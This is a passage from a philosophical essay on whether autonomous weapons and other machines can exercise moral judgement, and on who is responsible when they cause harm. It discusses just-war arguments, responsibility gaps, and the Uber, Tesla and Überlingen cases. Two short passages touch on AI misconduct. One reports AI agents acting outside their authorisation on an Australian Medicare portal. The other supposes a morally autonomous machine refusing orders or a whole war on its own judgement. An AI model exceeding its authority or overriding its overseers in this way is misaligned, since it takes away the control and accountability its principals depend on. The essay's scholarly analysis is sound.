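Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser wanted an objection that better engineering could not remove. They offered two in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). The first three steps below follow the summary in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), and the last two connect them to killing:

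1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can write moral judgement down as a complete set of rules.
2. Nobody can do that.
3. So machines cannot exercise moral judgement.
4. Only something that can exercise moral judgement may decide to kill.
5. So machines may not decide to kill.

The second premise has good support. The philosopher John McDowell argued that however carefully someone drew up a moral code, applying it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. Véliz's programmer, whose machine refused to vaccinate children because the injections made them cry, had the same problem.

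The first premise is weaker because, as Philosophical Disquisitions points out, a machine can infer its own principles from a large set of examples. Tests by Kilov and colleagues give this some support, but several of the models struggled with irrelevant details, which are abundant on a battlefield.

The fourth premise is also doubtful. Philosophical Disquisitions imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who is slow and often misreads the scene, so that he picks a wrong target 20 per cent of the time. A machine with no moral judgement does so 5 per cent of the time. A civilian nearby would have good reason to prefer the machine. Purves and his colleagues concede some of this, and their second objection applies even to a machine that always picks the right target:

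1. Whoever decides to kill in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for reasons at all, because it has no beliefs or desires and cannot take anything to be a reason.
3. So there is something morally wrong with letting a machine decide to kill, even when the target is lawful.

A racist might join the army to kill people of the enemy's race but obey every rule and shoot only lawful targets. Most people would still rather he were not in the army, partly because they don't trust him to keep obeying the rules when nobody is watching, and partly because he despises the people he kills. Neither reason counts against machines as such, since testers can measure how reliable a machine is, and a machine doesn't despise anyone.

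Purves and his colleagues have a better comparison, a sociopathic soldier who is unmoved by moral reasons. They accept that some sociopaths will get into any army, but think it would be much worse for a state to recruit them as a matter of policy. That seems right, but mainly because sociopaths might be dangerous. If long experience showed that units of sociopaths killed fewer civilians than other units, the army would find it hard to explain to a dead civilian's family why it had turned sociopaths away.

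The objection has an odd consequence for landmines, which Purves and his colleagues accept. It would apply to a mine that could tell soldiers from children, because that mine would choose whom to kill without having the right reasons, but not to an ordinary mine, which kills whoever treads on it. They think other reasons can outweigh the objection, so they would weigh it against the smart mine's advantages. Still, it is hard to believe that being unable to spare a child makes the ordinary mine better in any respect.

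Some who object that autonomous weapons can't act for the right reasons limited the objection to life-and-death decisions, hoping it wouldn't apply to driverless cars. But a car that can't avoid hitting one of two pedestrians also makes a life-and-death decision. If engineers may let the car make the safer choice even though it doesn't act for the right reasons, then lacking those reasons can't be a decisive objection to a weapon.

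### Whether lawful killing requires human judgement

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, based his objection on law in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Killing someone in war is lawful only if somebody has judged that the circumstances justify it.
2. Only human beings can make that judgement, because it involves interpreting the law and not just processing data.
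3. So it is unlawful to let a machine decide to kill, however accurate the machine is.

A comparison with courts makes it attractive to require that a person decide whether to kill. A defendant has a right to have people hear her case, and a program that perfectly predicted juries' verdicts would not satisfy that right. But enemy soldiers get no hearing before a sniper shoots them, because the law lets him attack them simply for being combatants. Judgement matters more when civilians are nearby, because how many civilian deaths would be excessive depends on what the attack would achieve and whether there is another way to achieve it.

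The racist soldier meets Asaro's requirement as long as he judges each target correctly, because it concerns judgement rather than motive. Landmines and long-range missiles are harder cases. An officer judges the circumstances before she fires a missile, but a bus may stop beside the target while the missile is in the air. Someone who lays a mine makes a judgement about the place but never about the person who steps there. If any of these attacks are lawful, the law must accept some judgements that people make in advance, so Asaro has to say how far in advance they can be made and how detailed they must be.

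Suppose a commander sends a machine to attack ships for ten minutes in a stretch of sea where there are only enemy warships. She has already judged nearly everything that matters. She has not done so if she sends it to patrol a city for a month, because families will move in and out of buildings and some fighters will surrender. *A case for “killer robots”* quotes Susanne Burri's similar view that the machine need not be a sophisticated moral deliberator if a conscientious commander uses it only where it can recognise lawful targets. So Asaro's first premise supports strict limits on time, place and type of target, but not a ban on every machine that selects targets.

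### The dignity argument

In 2013 Christof Heyns, the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked states to declare a moratorium on these weapons. His report helped to make the dignity argument prominent, and it can be put like this:

1. Everyone has a right that nobody and nothing should decide to kill them without being able to grasp the value of their life.
2. A machine cannot grasp the value of a life.
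3. So people who let a machine decide to kill someone do that person a distinct wrong, even if the person is a lawful target.

Sparrow draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that even in war, whatever we do to people intentionally must treat them as persons. If a machine chooses the target, it seems nobody has considered the target as a person.

The same could be true of older weapons. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates usually doesn't know whom she will kill, and a mine kills anyone who sets it off. Sparrow points out that if an officer can respect the people she kills with missiles or mines, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon can too. He adds that the comparison might instead make people more uneasy about missiles and mines. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that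 critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much whether a machine or a human kills a combatant.

The racist soldier raises a further problem because he can grasp the value of his victims' lives, as the first premise requires, but refuses to acknowledge it. That seems a worse insult than anything a machine could do. A defender of the argument can reply that both wrong the victim, but then the capacity to grasp a life's value protects the victim's dignity only if the killer uses it.

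Soldiers sometimes spare enemies they could lawfully kill. George Orwell wrote that in the Spanish Civil War he didn't shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, because the man was visibly a fellow creature. The man was a lawful target, so a machine that followed the law perfectly could have shot him. An artillery crew might also have killed him, without ever seeing him. The dignity argument is therefore most convincing when a machine replaces a person who would have seen the target and could have held back, and less convincing when it replaces a missile.

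Sparrow also argues from convention. Soldiers must not mutilate enemy corpses, although the dead feel nothing, because mutilation expresses contempt, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on shared customs. Most people now think that sending a robot to kill someone also expresses contempt. Sparrow concludes that it therefore does, and that this is enough to justify a treaty against such weapons.

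Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, expect people to stop seeing killing by robots as disrespectful once robots become familiar, just as shoppers lost their reluctance to use self-checkout machines. Few people now think artillery is more disrespectful than fighting face to face. Simpson and Müller may be right, but a future change in attitudes would not remove the insult to a person who would feel it today. Sparrow admits that relying on convention makes the case weaker than critics would like. If their prediction is correct, the case is also temporary.

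### Whether the machine decides anything

These objections to machines deciding to kill matter less if the machine only carries out a person's decision. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) divides an attack into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Much modern equipment leaves only the choice of target to a person. A supervised autonomous weapon can do all four steps while a person watches and is able to stop it.

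MacIntosh (2017) compares using an autonomous weapon to sending a soldier into battle, since in both cases someone hands a task to an agent they don't directly control. Sparrow thinks it is often more plausible to treat the weapon as the commander's means of killing. He adds that the more its defenders praise its ability to make complex decisions, the harder it is to believe the weapon is only a tool.

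One way to choose between these views is to ask the commander why she killed a particular man. If she used a missile, she can say that he was in the building she chose, but if she used an autonomous drone, she may only be able to say that it classed him as a soldier. If she knows what the drone looks for and how often it is wrong, she has made her own decision under uncertainty, much like an artillery officer who knows how widely his shells scatter. If she has no idea why it picked this man and not his neighbour, she left the choice between them to the drone.

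The drone can decide without weighing reasons as a pilot would. How much this matters depends on the decision. A commander could toss a coin to decide which of six enemy warships to hit first, so she loses little by leaving that choice to a machine. But a person ought to think about whether a man on a roof is a sniper or is mending an aerial. In the first case, the commander may still have acted for the right reasons and respected the crews. If a machine decides the second case, no person has considered whether the man is a lawful target, and all three objections apply.

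According to the Ukrainian experts, the software used at Zaporizhzhia selected only what to hit at the petrol station. The operators would have been just as guilty if they, rather than the software, had aimed at the propane tanks.

### A worked comparison of errors

The numbers in this example are invented. In a campaign of 1,000 attacks, soldiers would strike the wrong target 30 times and a machine would do so 20 times. Each wrong strike would kill one of the 10,000 civilians in the area.

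| | Attacks | Wrong strikes | Average risk to each civilian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 1,000 | 30 | 0.3 per cent |
| Machine | 1,000 | 20 | 0.2 per cent |
| Machine whose errors share a cause | 1,000 | None in nine campaigns out of ten, 200 in the other | 0.2 per cent over the ten campaigns |
| Machine that makes attacks cheaper | 2,000 | 40 | 0.4 per cent |

In the first two rows, the machine saves ten lives. Sparrow objects that an army can't excuse negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by pointing out that other armies kill three. Simpson and Müller reply that villagers in a valley that floods are better off with a dam that might burst, if it lowers their overall risk of drowning. This reply is incomplete because an army chooses how to train its soldiers and whether to attack, whereas no one chooses a flood. The machine should be compared with the best soldiers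 the army could reasonably send. If better training would cut the soldiers' wrong strikes to 15, the machine's 20 would no longer be an improvement.

#### If the errors share a cause

If soldiers' errors were independent of one another, about 95 per cent of campaigns would have between 20 and 40 errors. But all copies of a machine run the same software, so they can all make the same mistake. Suppose the machine mistakes irrigation pipes for rocket launchers, and farmers carry such pipes in one campaign out of ten. It then makes 200 wrong strikes in that campaign and none in the others. Over ten campaigns, it still kills fewer civilians than the soldiers do, 200 compared with 300.

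However, the army might not discover the fault in trials. If it tested the machine in five campaigns, there would be a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) that none of them involved pipes, and the machine would seem perfect. Someone would have to check the strikes to notice the fault, but engineers could then correct every copy at once, which nobody can do with soldiers. If they corrected it after 50 wrong strikes, the machine's average would fall to five per campaign.

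The machine's errors would also all fall on the same people. If 1,000 of the 10,000 civilians are farmers who carry pipes, their average risk from the machine is 2 per cent and everyone else's is zero. If soldiers had made the attacks, the farmers' risk would have been 0.3 per cent. Simpson and Müller accept that people who impose a risk must try to protect each person, and not just lower the total risk. They think autonomous weapons can meet this requirement because everyone's risk would fall. Here the farmers' risk rises, so the weapon fails their test even though it kills fewer civilians.

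Soldiers' errors can share a cause too. Arkin's list of reasons for war crimes includes unclear orders, weak leadership and the wish for revenge after heavy losses, all of which can affect a whole unit at once. Soldiers' errors are therefore less predictable than they look when treated as independent.

#### If attacks become cheaper

If cheap machines lead the army to make 2,000 attacks instead of 1,000, an error rate of 2 per cent produces 40 wrong strikes instead of 20. Above 1,500 attacks, the machines kill more civilians than the soldiers would have killed in 1,000. Simpson and Müller require that civilians face less risk from a force with robots than from an all-human force, so the machines would fail this condition despite being more accurate. Walsh, Russell and Tegmark, in *Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons*, fear a much larger increase from cheap miniature robots that someone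 could use to kill thousands of people anonymously.

More attacks don't always mean more deaths, because a thousand precise strikes might replace an artillery bombardment that would have killed hundreds of civilians. An army would have to compare everything it does using autonomous weapons to everything it would have done without them.

#### If the objection is one of principle

If a machine makes 980 correct strikes and 20 mistaken ones, someone who thinks it is always wrong to let a machine decide to kill objects to all 1,000. She would still object if it made no mistakes. Purves and his colleagues think their objection can be outweighed. Saving ten lives may not be enough to outweigh it, but saving some number must be, and they have to say what that number is.

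An absolute objection is harder to defend, because the army's own soldiers would kill the ten extra civilians. A critic who advises the army to use the more dangerous of two methods can't say that she is only letting ten people die to avoid doing wrong herself. She can consistently say that the army should not attack at all, but that is an objection to the war or the attack.

### If the machine became a full moral agent

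A machine that was a full moral agent could exercise moral judgement and act for moral reasons, so neither objection from Purves and his colleagues would apply to it. The machine might still act for bad reasons, as soldiers do. The dignity argument would not apply either, because a full moral agent could grasp the value of a life. The argument might still apply to Semler's unconscious agent, which would not know what suffering is like.

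Asaro's objection would not apply to a machine that is a full moral agent if the objection is about the ability to judge. It would still apply if it is about authority, since a tourist with excellent judgement is a full moral agent but has no authority to order an air strike. A state could give a machine that authority by law, as it does when it commissions an officer. Some people might still want only humans to have it, for reasons like those Semler gives for preferring human jurors.

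If machines were full moral agents, the objections based on numbers would remain. Moral agents make mistakes, copies of one agent would tend to make the same mistakes, and cheap attacks would still become more common. Sparrow's objection that nobody would be responsible for what the machine did would no longer hold, because the machine itself could be held responsible.

Fully autonomous machines would also raise a new objection. Simpson and Müller report Sparrow's argument that the lives of such machines would probably have moral value, so sending them to war in place of soldiers would have no moral benefit. This also weakens Arkin's case, which relies on commanders being free to sacrifice the machine. A machine that could fear for its life might shoot first for the same reason a soldier does.

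A full moral agent could also refuse orders. Soldiers have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders, and Arkin wants robots to have an "ethical governor" that would stop them from making unlawful attacks. But engineers would choose the grounds on which the governor blocks an attack. A full moral agent could find its own grounds, and might conclude that the whole war was unjust and refuse to fight in it. If its makers removed its capacity to refuse orders it thought wrong, it could no longer act differently when the moral reasons were different. It would then no longer be a full moral agent, and the objections based on lack of agency would apply again.

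Some philosophers hope that soldiers who refuse to fight will make unjust wars rarer. Simpson and Müller note that robots could weaken this check by letting governments fight with fewer people. Machines that could refuse might restore the check or even strengthen it, because copies with the same values and information would probably all refuse together. A government would then risk losing its whole force at once, even in a just war, if the machines misjudged it.

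## Who is responsible when a machine causes harm

If a soldier shoots prisoners, a court can try him and may also try the officer who gave the order. If a machine that is not a full moral agent kills them, trying the machine seems pointless, and it may be hard to show that any person did wrong. Philosophers use the term *responsibility gap* for cases where a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. The concern is with machines that do things nobody chose. The Zaporizhzhia drone left no such gap, because people chose the petrol station as its target.

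### Machines that learn after they leave the factory

The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has control. The manual describes what the machine will do, and the operator accepts responsibility for that when she switches it on. The same is true of a candle, although its manual is unwritten. A man who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

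Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that goes on learning. Matthias describes software that controls sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower and adapts to the traffic. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, it should learn to keep idle lifts there, then stop when the conference ends. Suppose it leaves an executive stranded for half an hour and he misses an important meeting. The software learned the rule that stranded him by trial and error, not from the manufacturer, and a system that learns this way has to make some errors.

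Matthias argues that programmers lose control of machines by degrees. Someone who writes a conventional program can find the line that caused an error, but nobody can do that with a neural network, so engineers have to test it to find out what it will do. If the network keeps learning in use, the test results go out of date. He thinks that society will not give up such machines and that it would be unjust to blame people for what they could not control.

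But people are often responsible for harms they could not predict in detail. A drunk driver doesn't know whether he will hit anyone, but he is to blame if he does, because he had no right to take the risk. A lift company can estimate how often its software will strand somebody and decide whether that is acceptable. Matthias dismisses such statistics in a footnote because they don't guarantee against errors, but responsibility does not require a guarantee. In another footnote, he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning.

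If the company did take every reasonable precaution, the executive's wait looks like an accident. Matthias accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, such as when a technician steers a Mars vehicle into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. A learning machine therefore raises a new problem only if the harm it causes differs from an accident.

### Sparrow's search for someone to put on trial

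*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) describes a harm that does not seem like an accident. An aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The machine has not malfunctioned. It has full knowledge of the situation and reasons for what it does, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should face one here.

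The programmers would be at fault if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns from experience may make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when artillery shells land off target. Sparrow thinks this is right for existing weapons. But if a machine really chose its own targets, the officer's orders would influence its actions without determining them, and she could be punished for a decision she didn't control.

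The last candidate is the machine, which Sparrow rules out because nobody could punish it. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, since a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths. If nobody can be, he argues, an army treats its enemies like vermin, and their relatives never learn who killed them and why. He accepts that individual accidents may be nobody's fault, but objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

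Sparrow expects that armies will eventually lack the time and the secure radio links to have a person approve every strike. Even a fighter pilot who makes the final decision may depend on software to identify hostile aircraft. Matthias sees a similar problem in medicine. A pathologist could check every diagnosis a cancer-detecting program made, but the program is meant for places that have no pathologist.

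Sparrow's argument against blaming the commander assumes that nobody else is responsible for what an autonomous agent does. He admits in a note that this is an oversimplification, because other people can share responsibility for the circumstances in which it acts. This matters for his own comparison with child soldiers. A commander who sends a ten-year-old into battle does not fully control what the child does, and the child understands too little to deserve punishment. Sparrow thinks future machines could be in the same position. Yet few people would excuse the commander for this lack of control, because giving a weapon to someone he couldn't control is a large part of what he did wrong.

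The story of the surrendering soldiers is also hard to interpret, because Sparrow explains that the machine's "reasons" are the ones an observer would attribute to it, and might be only the output of an internal calculation. If so, the machine resembles dangerously unreliable equipment, and the question is whether anyone should have known about the danger. If it literally understood that the soldiers were surrendering and killed them anyway, it is much less obvious that the machine bears no responsibility.

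### Whether a machine must suffer to deserve blame

Sparrow argues that a machine cannot be responsible for a wrong because it cannot suffer. In his view, someone is responsible only if it would be appropriate to punish them, and punishment has to make the wrongdoer suffer. He considers docking a robot's wages, locking it up and damaging it, but argues that none of these would count as punishment unless the robot's suffering moved people enough that they would feel they had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent.

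The second step is plausible if punishment is meant to give wrongdoers the suffering they deserve. Sparrow thinks deterrence probably requires suffering too, but a machine could be built to avoid penalties without feeling them, as a chess program avoids losing its queen. He also concedes in a note that punishment meant to reform offenders may not require suffering.

Blame can also serve purposes that have little to do with punishment. A woman whose brother has lied to her may want him to admit it and stop, and she might be upset if he suffered over it. *Find the Gap* quotes the philosopher Daniel Tigard as saying that people often hold others to account because they want the future to be better than the past. Tigard also points out, in a note to *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), that courts fine corporations, which are unlikely to respond to punishment as Sparrow requires.

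So the inability to suffer doesn't by itself put a machine beyond blame, but it doesn't follow that blaming one makes sense. The woman wants her brother to admit the lie because he sees what was wrong with it, whereas a chatbot that apologises whenever a user complains doesn't seem to understand what it did. This lack of understanding is a better reason than Sparrow's for excluding machines from blame, but it might not apply to every future machine, particularly if Semler is right that moral understanding doesn't require consciousness.

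Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, thinks people don't demand even understanding from one another. In her example, a man breaks his promise to help a friend move house because he wants to see the end of a match. The friend's resentment hurts him, so he turns up next time, though he may have learned nothing about why promises matter. Gogoshin argues that blame mainly trains people to behave well, so a robot that reliably followed moral rules would meet the standard people actually apply.

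That underrates how much people care about motives. P. F. Strawson, whose 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment" is Gogoshin's starting point, observed that people resent someone treading on their hand far more if he did it out of contempt than by accident, though it hurts just as much. Gogoshin can reply that people only infer contempt from behaviour, but they resent the contempt, and the behaviour is just evidence of it, as with the stranger who shouts on the bus.

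### Agreeing in advance to answer for a machine

Even if nobody controls what a machine does, somebody could agree beforehand to be responsible for it. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that a person give up some of her freedom in exchange for the prestige of a high office, by letting her future depend partly on what an unpredictable machine does. A general, for example, might have to accept responsibility for everything the autonomous weapons under her command do, including what she could not have prevented.

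Agreeing to take the blame does not make someone blameworthy. If an innocent man offers to go to prison in his brother's place, a court should refuse. The general's agreement would still give her new duties, such as finding out what happened, explaining it to the families and resigning if the failure is serious enough. It would also give her a strong reason not to sign until she had seen the test results. Her agreement would address much of Sparrow's concern about relatives who never get an answer, but only if she was free to refuse, because a lieutenant who signs on his colonel's orders has not accepted responsibility.

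Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, thinks armies can solve the problem by dividing responsibility along the chain of command. For example, one officer may have approved the weapon for use in cities, another skipped a trial, and a third launched it near a school. Each could be responsible for their own decision, even if none is responsible for everything the weapon did. This works well when somebody in the chain decided badly, but if everyone decided well, it spreads responsibility among people who did nothing wrong.

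### Paying for harm without being at fault

The law has long made people pay for harm that was not their fault. In many countries, the owner of an escaped tiger must compensate anyone it mauls, however strong the cage was. Employers pay for harm their staff wrongfully cause at work, and manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products, often without proof of carelessness. European Union countries have until December 2026 to adopt new rules that explicitly treat software as a product.

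These rules make sense even if nobody is to blame, because the company that profits from a machine can usually pay the damages, can insure itself, and is better placed than the victim to make the machine safer. So Matthias's executive could get his money back without anyone having to show that the lift company controlled what its software learned.

Strict liability can compensate the soldiers' families, but it doesn't settle who should be tried for the killings, which was Sparrow's question. Criminal courts generally require proof that the defendant intended the harm, knew of the danger or was seriously careless. Some legal doctrines extend responsibility to superiors, so a commander can be guilty of her subordinates' crimes if she should have known about them and did nothing. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* describes a survey by the legal scholar Neha Jain of doctrines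 that might cover autonomous weapons. But a commander who had no way of knowing what a weapon would do is no more guilty under a should-have-known rule than under an ordinary one.

### Machines that are responsible in a limited sense

Tigard thinks the debate treats responsibility as a single thing. He distinguishes three senses of it, which he borrows from David Shoemaker. In Gogoshin's summary, an act is *attributable* to someone if it reflects her character. She is *answerable* for it if it reflects her judgement about reasons, and *accountable* for it if it reflects her regard for other people. Tigard suggests that a machine could be responsible in one of these senses but not the others.

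A hospital program might keep sending elderly patients to the back of the queue. This pattern is attributable to the program in the weak sense that pulling to the left is attributable to a badly aligned car. If the program can explain why it ranked a patient low, and change the ranking when a nurse shows that the reason was bad, it is also answerable to some extent. But resenting it for not caring about elderly patients would be a mistake if it can't care about anyone.

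Answerability is the most useful of the three here, because people could demand it of a machine without assuming that the machine feels anything. *Should Care Robots Answer?* adds that a proper answer has to be sincere and directed at moral standards. This condition is hard for language models to meet, because the explanations they give often did not determine what they did. A machine that met it would still not deserve punishment, so it could not take the pilot's place in Sparrow's trial.

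Mäkelä and Hakli (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, doubt that a robot could be responsible even if it had all the capacities a moral agent usually needs. They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that responsibility depends on a person's history. Mele imagines a woman who is brainwashed overnight into having someone else's values. She can still reason as well as ever, but she acquired the values without using her own judgement, so Mele holds that she is not responsible for acting on them if she cannot get rid of them. Mäkelä and Hakli think that being engineered undermines a robot's autonomy in a similar way.

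The comparison is imperfect because the brainwashing overrode the woman's own values, and a newly built robot has none to override. In that respect the robot is more like the ambitious surgeon whose genes a clinic chose, and people could fairly blame the surgeon.

*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* discusses groups that combine people and robots. Such a group is easier to hold responsible than a robot alone. An ambulance service whose dispatchers work with a program can explain a fatal delay, apologise and retrain its staff, although the program could do none of this by itself. People already hold companies responsible on much the same basis. But the program doesn't share the service's guilt merely because it contributed to the delay, since a broken telephone could have contributed too.

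### Whether a gap would matter

Another argument, from Tigard, is that there is no responsibility gap to fill. As *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* explains it, if the harm can be traced to a person, that person is responsible, and otherwise no one ought to be held responsible. When lightning kills a walker, for example, nobody considers the lack of someone to blame a failure of justice.

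Unlike lightning, however, a machine can replace people who answered for their decisions. If a government transfers parole decisions from a board to a program and makes nobody answerable for the program's mistakes, prisoners lose the ability they had before to hold someone responsible. They can object to this arrangement even if, once it is in place, nobody deserves blame for a particular mistake.

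Before writing *Tragic Choices*, John Danaher argued in "Robots, law and the retribution gap" (2016) that people who see an agent cause serious harm want to punish somebody for it. As robots cause more of the harm, he argued, this desire will increasingly have no proper target, leaving what he called a *retribution gap*. Danaher worried that the public would turn on scapegoats or lose confidence in the law, but he noted that people who oppose retribution might welcome this gap.

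The desire for retribution can lead to scapegoating even if that desire is misguided. But that risk gives nobody a reason to punish an innocent officer, because a court that convicted her to satisfy the public would be scapegoating her, as Danaher feared.

In *Tragic Choices*, Danaher goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients will wrong or fail somebody whatever she does, and she may feel guilty about it for years. Letting a machine choose would spare her that burden, but it would not spare the people who wrote the machine's criteria, and the family of the patient who died might reasonably want an explanation from them.

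A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm and nobody is to blame. In "Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps" (2022), Peter Königs argues that it is unclear when these gaps occur, and that neither their bad consequences nor the rules of just war show them to be a serious problem. Suppose a new braking system would cut a country's road deaths from 1,000 a year to 600, and nobody would be to blame for any of the 600, whereas someone would have been to blame for some of the 1,000. It would be perverse to reject the system and let 400 more people die each year just so that someone could be blamed for some of the deaths. Königs seems right that a gap is not a decisive objection to a machine that saves many lives, but it can still be a drawback. If two braking systems were equally safe but only one was backed by a company that would investigate each death, people would have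 good reason to choose that one.

### A test driver in Arizona

Courts have had to assign responsibility even though philosophers still disagree about it. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to take over in an emergency but was looking at her phone.

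Federal investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. They also criticised Uber for assessing the risks poorly, supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention when a machine usually works without their help.

In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The criminal court treated only the person in the driving seat as responsible. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury weighed her conduct against Uber's.

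### A divided verdict in Florida

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went past a stop sign, through a junction and into a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee settled with the victims, and Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in federal court in Miami. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The plaintiffs said that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

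In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla said it would appeal, and asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

The jury divided all responsibility between a man and a company and assigned none to Autopilot. The punitive damages also support Tigard's point that courts punish companies, though Sparrow could reply that Tesla's shareholders and managers can suffer.

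### Agents that exceed their authority

The same question has come up with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. In 2026, agents acted outside their authorisation in a case involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A parliamentary hearing in October looked to OpenAI for an answer, not to the agents.

Here the company is answerable in the ordinary sense. It can say what its agents were set up to do, what went wrong and what it will change. If it said instead that an agent had acted on its own initiative, it would be repeating the argument Air Canada made about its chatbot, which the tribunal rejected. But a company can be answerable without being guilty, since it may owe the public a full explanation of something it took every reasonable step to prevent.

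### Whether the blame was fair

In these cases, institutions looked for a person or company to hold responsible and found one. The cases can't show that a machine is never responsible, because a court in Arizona or Florida has no way to convict or fine a machine. They also don't refute Sparrow, who expected armies to hold commanders responsible and objected that this could be unjust to them.

Vasquez's case is harder to judge. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a human operator who absorbs the blame for a system she barely controls, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Vasquez had more control than that. She could have braked if she had been watching, and watching was her job, so some blame was fair. But Uber gave her a task that people are known to be bad at, and had stopped putting a second employee in its test cars. Prosecutors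 thought they could prove a crime against her but not against the company, so her conviction doesn't mean that Uber deserved less blame.

The Florida jury did compare the two parties, but its percentages are rough, and another jury might have put Tesla's share of the fault at 20 or 50 per cent on the same evidence. Neither case tests Matthias's argument, because Vasquez and McGee had both taken their eyes off the road. A court would have to face the responsibility gap he describes only if the maker had tested the machine properly, the operator had been paying attention, and the machine had still killed someone because of something it had learned to do.

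## The record of safety-critical automation in aircraft, cars and medicine

The Florida jury had to decide who should pay for one crash, not whether people are safer when machines drive. Answering the second question takes a record of many journeys. Airlines, air forces, car companies and hospitals have used automation long enough to have comparable records.

A machine's lack of moral agency seems to matter less here than in war. A driverless car that kills a pedestrian has not targeted her, so the dignity argument and Asaro's demand for a legal judgement about each killing largely do not apply. Most of what the car does, such as keeping to its lane and stopping at red lights, also requires reliability rather than moral judgement, and a driver's motive for braking does not affect how soon the car stops.

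Some safety-critical machines have to rank people's interests. Suppose a car overtakes a cyclist while a lorry is passing on the other side. Moving away from the lorry makes the car's passengers safer and the cyclist less safe. Cars make this trade-off many times a day, while hardly any car will ever have to choose which of two pedestrians to hit. Engineers decide how to share the risk when they set how much room the car leaves on each side, whether or not they think of this as ethics. The trade-off is plainer in hospital triage, where seeing one patient sooner means seeing another later.

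### The collision at Überlingen

Airliners carry a device called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision is imminent. The devices on two converging aircraft coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend". The pilots then fly the manoeuvre themselves.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots were flying at the same height on crossing paths near Überlingen, in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders. Forty-three seconds before the collision, a controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the planes' automatic collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the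 Boeing to descend.

The Boeing's captain followed the instruction from his collision-avoidance system, TCAS, and descended. On the Tupolev, a copilot with no official role on that flight pointed out that TCAS had instructed them to climb, but the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction and told them the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. Both aircraft kept descending until they collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

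The Tupolev crew's decision to follow the controller instead of TCAS was understandable. Their manual prohibited manoeuvring against TCAS, but it also called air traffic control the basic system for avoiding collisions. They could not have known how limited the controller's information was. He was covering two workstations alone while his colleague rested, and maintenance work had removed the visual collision warning from his screen. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but could not reach him by telephone. The Zurich controller also never heard the Boeing's crew report that they were descending.

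BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do something else. The investigators, quoted by FlightGlobal, reasoned that the only response the system allows to its instruction is to follow it. This reason goes beyond the device's reliability, because each crew's instruction is safe only if the other crew follows theirs. If one pilot relies on his own judgement instead, the other pilot's compliance can cause a fatal collision.

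### The Boeing 737 MAX

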